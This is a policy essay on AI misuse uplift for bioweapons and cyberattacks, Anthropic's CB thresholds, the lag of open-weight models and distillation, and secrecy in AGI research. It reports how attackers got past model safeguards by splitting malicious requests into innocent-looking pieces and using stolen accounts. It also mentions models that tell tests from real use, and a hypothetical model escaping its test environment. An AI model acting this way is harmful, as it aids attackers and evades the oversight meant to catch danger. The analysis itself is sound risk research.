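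Open release is harder to judge because it makes misuse and careless deployment more likely but also helps independent alignment research and spreads power more widely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more definite about testing, and want developers to assess what ordinary users, the system's own designers and a thief with the weights could each make it do.

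## How much does AI help someone who wants to cause mass harm?

AI already helps hackers a great deal, and criminals and state-linked groups have used it to run large parts of real attacks. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. In the largest experiment so far, AI models from mid-2025 made little measurable difference to beginners in a laboratory, but newer models are more capable and skilled users can get more out of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

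### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other means available to them. A chatbot that explains how a virus enters a cell gives no uplift to a person who could read the same explanation in a textbook. A fair comparison therefore includes whatever the person would otherwise use, such as a search engine, instructional videos, or a friend with a biology degree.

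The simplest measure of how much AI helps is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. This ratio can mislead if the starting chance is left out. Raising someone's chance from one in a million to three in a million triples it, but adds only two successes per million attempts. Raising it from 10% to 15% multiplies it by only 1.5, but adds 50,000 successes per million attempts.

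Success rates also don't measure everything attackers gain. A hacker who could already break into one company a month gains a lot from a tool that lets him break into one a day. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes people the company caught misusing its Claude models, investigators therefore consider the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

Testing a model by itself cannot measure uplift. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model on restricted release, scored 0.58 on a virology exam on which human experts averaged 0.22. But the exam leaves out the user, who has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and then do the work by hand.

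### The trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to work with or without AI. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The 77 people in the AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

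The trial consisted of five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants could largely choose which tasks to work on, but had to succeed at growing cells before trying to produce the virus. They received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. They could not ask anyone for help, so the trial compares AI with search engines, textbooks and videos, but not with a knowledgeable friend.

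The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

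The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

People with AI did seem to make somewhat more partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner, and across the tasks they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

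After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned, pooling the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate, the most informative number in the study, suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these users and models.

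Participants' habits help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Heavier AI users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

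### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial is good evidence about beginners in the summer of 2025. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, especially once people connect them to specialised biology tools.

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

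Skilled users are also better at spotting a model's mistakes. When Anthropic asked specialists and non-specialists to plan hypothetical attacks with Mythos 5.1, the model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and understated practical obstacles. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Experts have less to learn from a model but can make better use of what it offers.

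Some of these skilled users may work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence about how much AI would speed up a programme that already has laboratories and trained staff.

In some ways, however, the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Even the few participants who completed the central tasks were far from being able to make a weapon.

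### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a months-long trial. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. These precautions do not prove that the models would have helped.

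Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use such weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

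Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, although it finds it hard to be fully confident that they have. It has judged that they fall short of CB-2, but in June 2026 it called this a "much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model below CB-2 can therefore still be dangerous if a state uses it.

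Anthropic asked outside experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

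Another exercise tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, designed defences for a crop against an engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. This result is more worrying than that of the beginners' trial, although the teams only had to produce a plan, not make it work in a laboratory.

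Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reached the same conclusion about the newer model because it had not overcome several of these weaknesses.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes test results in which graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

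Those doubts seem justified, because the decision depends heavily on expert opinion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat for every new model. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

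The threshold has also moved. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier definition covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, whereas the current one requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, since a model could make a competent team much faster without replacing its best scientist.

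Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development, such as work on making viruses more transmissible. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with two of the company's weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

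CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) has a more alarming title than the cases support. Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, and the same research could contribute to vaccines. The cases do show that people doing sensitive work are willing to hide their location and identity to use these models.

### Criminals and spies with AI agents

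The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself and the developer can sometimes see it happen. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals acting alone, using AI in this way.

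One of the 2026 cases, an espionage operation that Anthropic linked to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents researched targets, set up fraudulent websites, sent phishing messages and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until the software no longer detected it. The human operator intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

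Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used Claude to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. In one theft, which took about 34 hours, they obtained login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The criminals often gave the agents a general goal without understanding the victim's network.

A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates divided the work differently. Its AI agents searched for unknown software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. People built and maintained the system, reviewed its output and took a more direct part in some of the break-ins. The group targeted about fifty organisations.

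Anthropic found that people generally chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI did much of the work in between. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) similarly describes humans as often overseeing the operations instead of carrying them out themselves. This is a large change in who does the work, but people still decided whom to attack and why.

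Independent evidence is limited. Reuters and the security publication CyberScoop reported Anthropic's own findings. In July 2026, Microsoft published a separate account of a method that the Russian operation used to steal data from hotel guests. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's description of the attack more than its estimate of how much AI contributed. Anthropic also has an interest in how capable and well protected its own product appears.

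These cases also lack a comparison group, because nobody observed the same attackers trying to do the same things without AI. The size of the uplift is therefore a matter of judgement. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, which is plausible given the speed of the attacks and the small number of people involved.

Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they probably exaggerate what a typical criminal achieves. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers a broader sample of 832 accounts. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. The cases could also understate what attackers can do with AI. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of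 its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open models or other providers.

None of the cyberattacks in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, and none caused mass casualties. The attackers wanted to make money, steal secrets or cause political embarrassment. The attack that came closest to physical danger was probably the one on an energy company, where criminals claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' home car chargers.

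### The steps between a model and a catastrophe

A person who wants to cause mass harm needs the knowledge to plan an attack, the materials for it, and the ability to carry it out, and must avoid arrest until it is finished. Their chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each of these four requirements, given that they have met the earlier ones.

Suppose each of these chances is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If AI supplied all the necessary knowledge, the first chance would rise to 100% and the total to one in 1,000, which is the most that help with knowledge alone could achieve. If AI instead doubled the chance at every step, the total would rise sixteenfold, to one in 625. Modest help with every step can therefore raise the overall chance more than complete help with one.

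*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that depend on which bottlenecks AI reduces. These would give developers a reason to act before a model could replace a top specialist, if they could measure each bottleneck reliably.

| Step | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | AI does not supply it | AI does not supply it |
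| Knowledge | Substantial help with literature and planning, little with new ideas | Substantial help, including finding flaws |
| Materials | Some help with finding suppliers | Few materials needed |
| Execution | Modest help for beginners in 2025, unclear for newer models | AI agents can do much of the work |
| Avoiding arrest | Some help in disguising the purpose of the work | Help in hiding malware and identities |

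AI could still affect intent indirectly, if people who once thought they could not carry out an attack began to consider one. The published cases provide little evidence about this, because most of the attackers already had a criminal, political or military purpose.

Materials are a serious obstacle to a biological attack, and a model cannot produce them, but it can help with the paperwork for buying restricted goods. Anthropic found an employee of a Moscow design bureau using Claude to look for suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses, draft misleading enquiries and plan how to get around European trade controls. Each request looked like ordinary office work, which made the purpose hard to detect.

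A case from Yemen illustrates the gap between knowing how to build a weapon and making it work. Anthropic caught a group in the north of the country using several copies of Claude as a software team for guided weapons. The group already had hardware and expertise, and Claude replaced some of the engineers. But when the group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

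AI can help attackers avoid detection, as with the Russian group's self-repairing malware. Other hackers ran their attacks through stolen AI accounts so that the activity appeared to come from the accounts' owners. Attackers also hide their purpose from the model. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently once the user divided the job into small, innocent-looking pieces.

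Using a hosted model also creates a new way to get caught, since Anthropic found these people by investigating activity on its own service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids that risk.

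## How quickly do dangerous capabilities spread?

By late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models, whose weights are kept private, by roughly three to seven months. The price of running a model of a given ability was also falling steeply. An attacker who cannot get today's best model can therefore expect an equivalent fairly soon, without an account that a developer could close. How much harm this causes depends partly on what defenders do in the meantime.

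### What carries a capability outwards

A developer that releases an impressive model shows its rivals what is possible, so they can pursue the approach knowing that it works. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and reproduce it. One such cycle began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By then every major laboratory was publishing research on the same idea, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. An updated R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's release.

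Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many, yet it scored 146 on the group's general index of ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Part of that gain may come from better training data, including answers generated by other companies' models.

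Meanwhile, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models a lone individual could run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

### The costs of building, copying and running

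Being the first to develop a capability is expensive, and the cost is rising. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending includes the cost of serving customers as well as developing models, but very few organisations could match it.

Copying a model is far cheaper than developing one. Anyone can download an open-weight model for little more than the cost of storing it, and a thief avoids the cost of training the model they steal. Distillation costs more than either because the imitator still has to train a model, but they can skip much of the research.

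Whoever holds a model then pays to run it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that trend held for a task that requires $1 million of model use today, the task would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of this rate that range from about 3-fold a year on a mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. The $5,900 in the illustration could therefore be much too high or much too low.

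The trend also covers only the cost of running models. Training a new frontier model has not become 13 times cheaper each year, as Anthropic's bills show. The other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment, materials and trustworthy accomplices, cost about what they did before. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether an attack would succeed against people trying to stop it.

A model's low running cost matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives prices for simulated break-ins to a corporate network. A run of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cost of one Opus 4.5 run would therefore buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro.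 But V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, and extra attempts help little if they all fail at the same step.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and counting the time since a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

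Other sources use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

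| Estimate, all from 2026 | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General, best US open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May | General, average over the period | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
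| Epoch AI, September | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

The choice of test matters even more. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, although they still preferred Fable for their daily work. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 fell far short of the leading US models when the British and American government institutes jointly tested its ability to attack software. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as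 a single number for much the same reason. The cybersecurity results are more relevant to the risk of cyberattacks than the general ones.

The general figures may also be too low. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Open models also lag further behind the leading companies' internal models than behind their released ones, because the companies hold back some of their strongest models and may release others months after training them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

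A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability, because progress comes in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60. This helps explain how AISI could put GLM-5.2 a few months behind while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

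It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues believe that open models take half as long to catch up in each era of AI development as in the one before. But they count only three eras, and their latest figure is 4.8 or 6 months, depending on which closed model they start from. The average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that this lag had stayed about the same.

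### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation works because it is easier to learn from a good answer than to discover it. Suppose a company wants its model to find security flaws. It sends thousands of programs to a stronger model, collects its explanations of the flaws in each, and trains its own model to produce similar explanations. The weaker model may learn a method that also works on programs it has never seen, especially if the explanations include the reasoning behind each answer.

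Developers commonly use the technique on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is a limited way to copy somebody else's model, because the imitator needs a competent model to begin with and its questions may miss much of what the original can do. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, and warned that the imitators could deliberately strip out security protections.

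The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other work, plausibly because closed models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks and so give an imitator fewer good answers to learn from. If so, a developer's safeguards could slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as block individual users, though they would not stop a rival from developing the skill by other means.

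### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says that it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than government direction.

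The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. They also allege that the companies got around regional restrictions by using a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

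American companies had made similar complaints. In February, according to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so a provider has to connect the accounts to detect the campaign.

It is harder to tell how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-72B model on 18 trillion tokens, and 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.06% of that. But a small number of well-chosen examples can change a model a great deal, so the small share doesn't show that distillation had little effect. Some of the advisory's dates are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's records date their release to August and September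 2025.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment when the advisory came out, according to The Next Web. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Much of the commerce ministry's reply concerns whether distillation is wrong, which leaves open how much of it these companies did.

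The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make a copy worse without alerting its maker. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected honest customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Followers chase a moving target

By the time a follower reaches the leader's old position, the leader may have improved. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 at the start of December 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 368. Leaders can improve quickly, even within a few weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, and Bogaart and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a 174 in November.

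Defenders have an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so organisations with access to Mythos 5 had about five months to look for weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable model. If a hospital used those months to find and fix the flaws in its software, an extortionist with the open model might find nothing to exploit.

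The head start helps only if the repairs reach the machines that need them. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It analyzed repairs that had not yet reached users and identified the flaws they fixed. An older capability was enough because the vulnerable software was still in use.

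Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A better model does not immediately give defenders vaccines or protective equipment, and human vulnerabilities are harder to fix than software vulnerabilities. A model that can give decisive help with a biological weapon will therefore remain just as dangerous after the leading developers have built better ones.

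## Should AGI research be kept secret?

Some AGI research probably should be kept secret, but the case for secrecy depends on what a laboratory wants to hide. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes a model much better at breaking into computers, and the model escapes from its test environment. The laboratory could hide the method, the model's existence, how well the model can hack, or the escape. Hiding the method may keep rivals and criminals from building a similar model. But if nobody outside the laboratory hears about the escape, other developers may repeat the mistake that caused it.

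Secrecy mostly delays other developers, since those behind have recently caught up with the leaders within months. Its value therefore depends on whether anyone uses the delay to make the technology safer or to prepare defences.

### What openness does to a race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can be more or less open about its science and code, safety techniques, systems' capabilities, or goals. Bostrom judges each choice by its effect on two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

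His main worry is that sharing science and code would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test safety controls after the rest of its system works. With a year's lead it could wait and stay ahead, but with a month's lead it would lose first place to a less careful competitor. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without such measures.

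Openness also makes it harder for one group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, but it doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. If chips are the scarce resource, published algorithms favour the states and companies that can afford the most chips. If only one more idea is needed, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and build AGI first.

Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety. Outside criticism may help safety research more than capabilities research, because developers can easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe but soon learn from tests what it can do. He thinks sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition matters because some alignment techniques also make models more useful. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may make rivals race harder.

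The right policy may also change over time. Ideas published decades before AGI would probably have spread anyway, so a laboratory could publish its early work and keep later work secret. But rivals would then have little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits. Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, but his argument against sharing methods is stronger now that several closely matched companies say they are trying to build AGI.

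### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Publishing a dangerous finding can help both the people who would misuse it and the people who would stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains how to compare these effects. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. People skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it gain the most. Publishing an idea mainly helps strong research teams, publishing code helps weaker ones, and publishing model weights helps those who can't afford to train a model.

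Publishing a finding helps defenders if it tells them something new, if a remedy exists, and if they can get the remedy to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Telling the software's maker first and the public later therefore makes sense.

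Biological weaknesses can't be fixed with an update, as software flaws can. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Publishing a way to make such a virus would help attackers but do very little for defenders.

Some physical weaknesses are also expensive to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a nuclear bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

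Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and companies can't easily stop employees from recognising people by their voices. Automatic detection may not solve the problem either. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and when its developers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder for the detector to identify.

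They tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. This judgement is only about security, and they acknowledge that publication also benefits science, the economy and public oversight.

AI agents now do much more hacking than they did in 2020, so the comparison with disclosing software flaws is more relevant. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the software's maker can repair it once told. But publishing the training method that made the model good at finding flaws does not identify a flaw to repair, and could improve attackers' models at many other tasks. The case for disclosing software flaws therefore does not extend to disclosing the methods used to train a dangerous model.

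### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI tried a limited form of secrecy in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails, or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI immediately released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

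OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks. It monitored online forums and gave four research organisations early access to investigate topics such as extremist use and the detection of machine-written text. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no large-scale misuse, though Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and skilled criminals could have been using the model undetected.

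The result doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or whether there was little harm to prevent. Delay was also becoming less useful, because students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs, partly to show how easily someone with bad intentions could do the same. OpenAI eventually accepted that motivated people could copy the model whether or not the company released the weights.

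Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. He later said that they were, and that researchers needed access to them for that reason. OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a flaw private while it is fixed, but a software patch could not stop readers from believing fake news.

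*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access during a staged release. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. This would improve on OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company chose its own partners.

Publication norms have changed a great deal since 2017, when most leading developers published their work. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that Google engineers openly shared the Transformer, the design on which GPT-2 is based. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann et al., 2023) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had suggested the culture of open publication might need to end. Anthropic said it rarely published research on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Companies still sometimes delay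 a wide release, but they now often give selected cyber defenders early access so that the defenders can prepare.

### Why one publisher is enough

The students who published GPT-2 made the other team's restraint much less effective. This can happen even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several groups can act alone, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

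Suppose ten groups each make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With twenty groups it would be 88%. To bring the chance for ten groups down to 10%, each would have to cut its own chance to about 1%.

Honest mistakes alone can lead a group to publish harmful research. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group estimates the value of publishing and publishes if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so publication would do harm, and the groups' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. With only four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%.

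They recommend that each group become less willing to act alone. The groups could discuss the decision, defer to one another, or demand stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. A vote would also help. If the ten groups published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would drop from 65% to about 0.015%. That figure assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent, but groups that read the same research may well make the same mistake.

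In the late 1970s, for example, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this was a mistake. But nobody could undo the publication, whereas a group that stays silent can usually publish later, as Wasil and colleagues point out.

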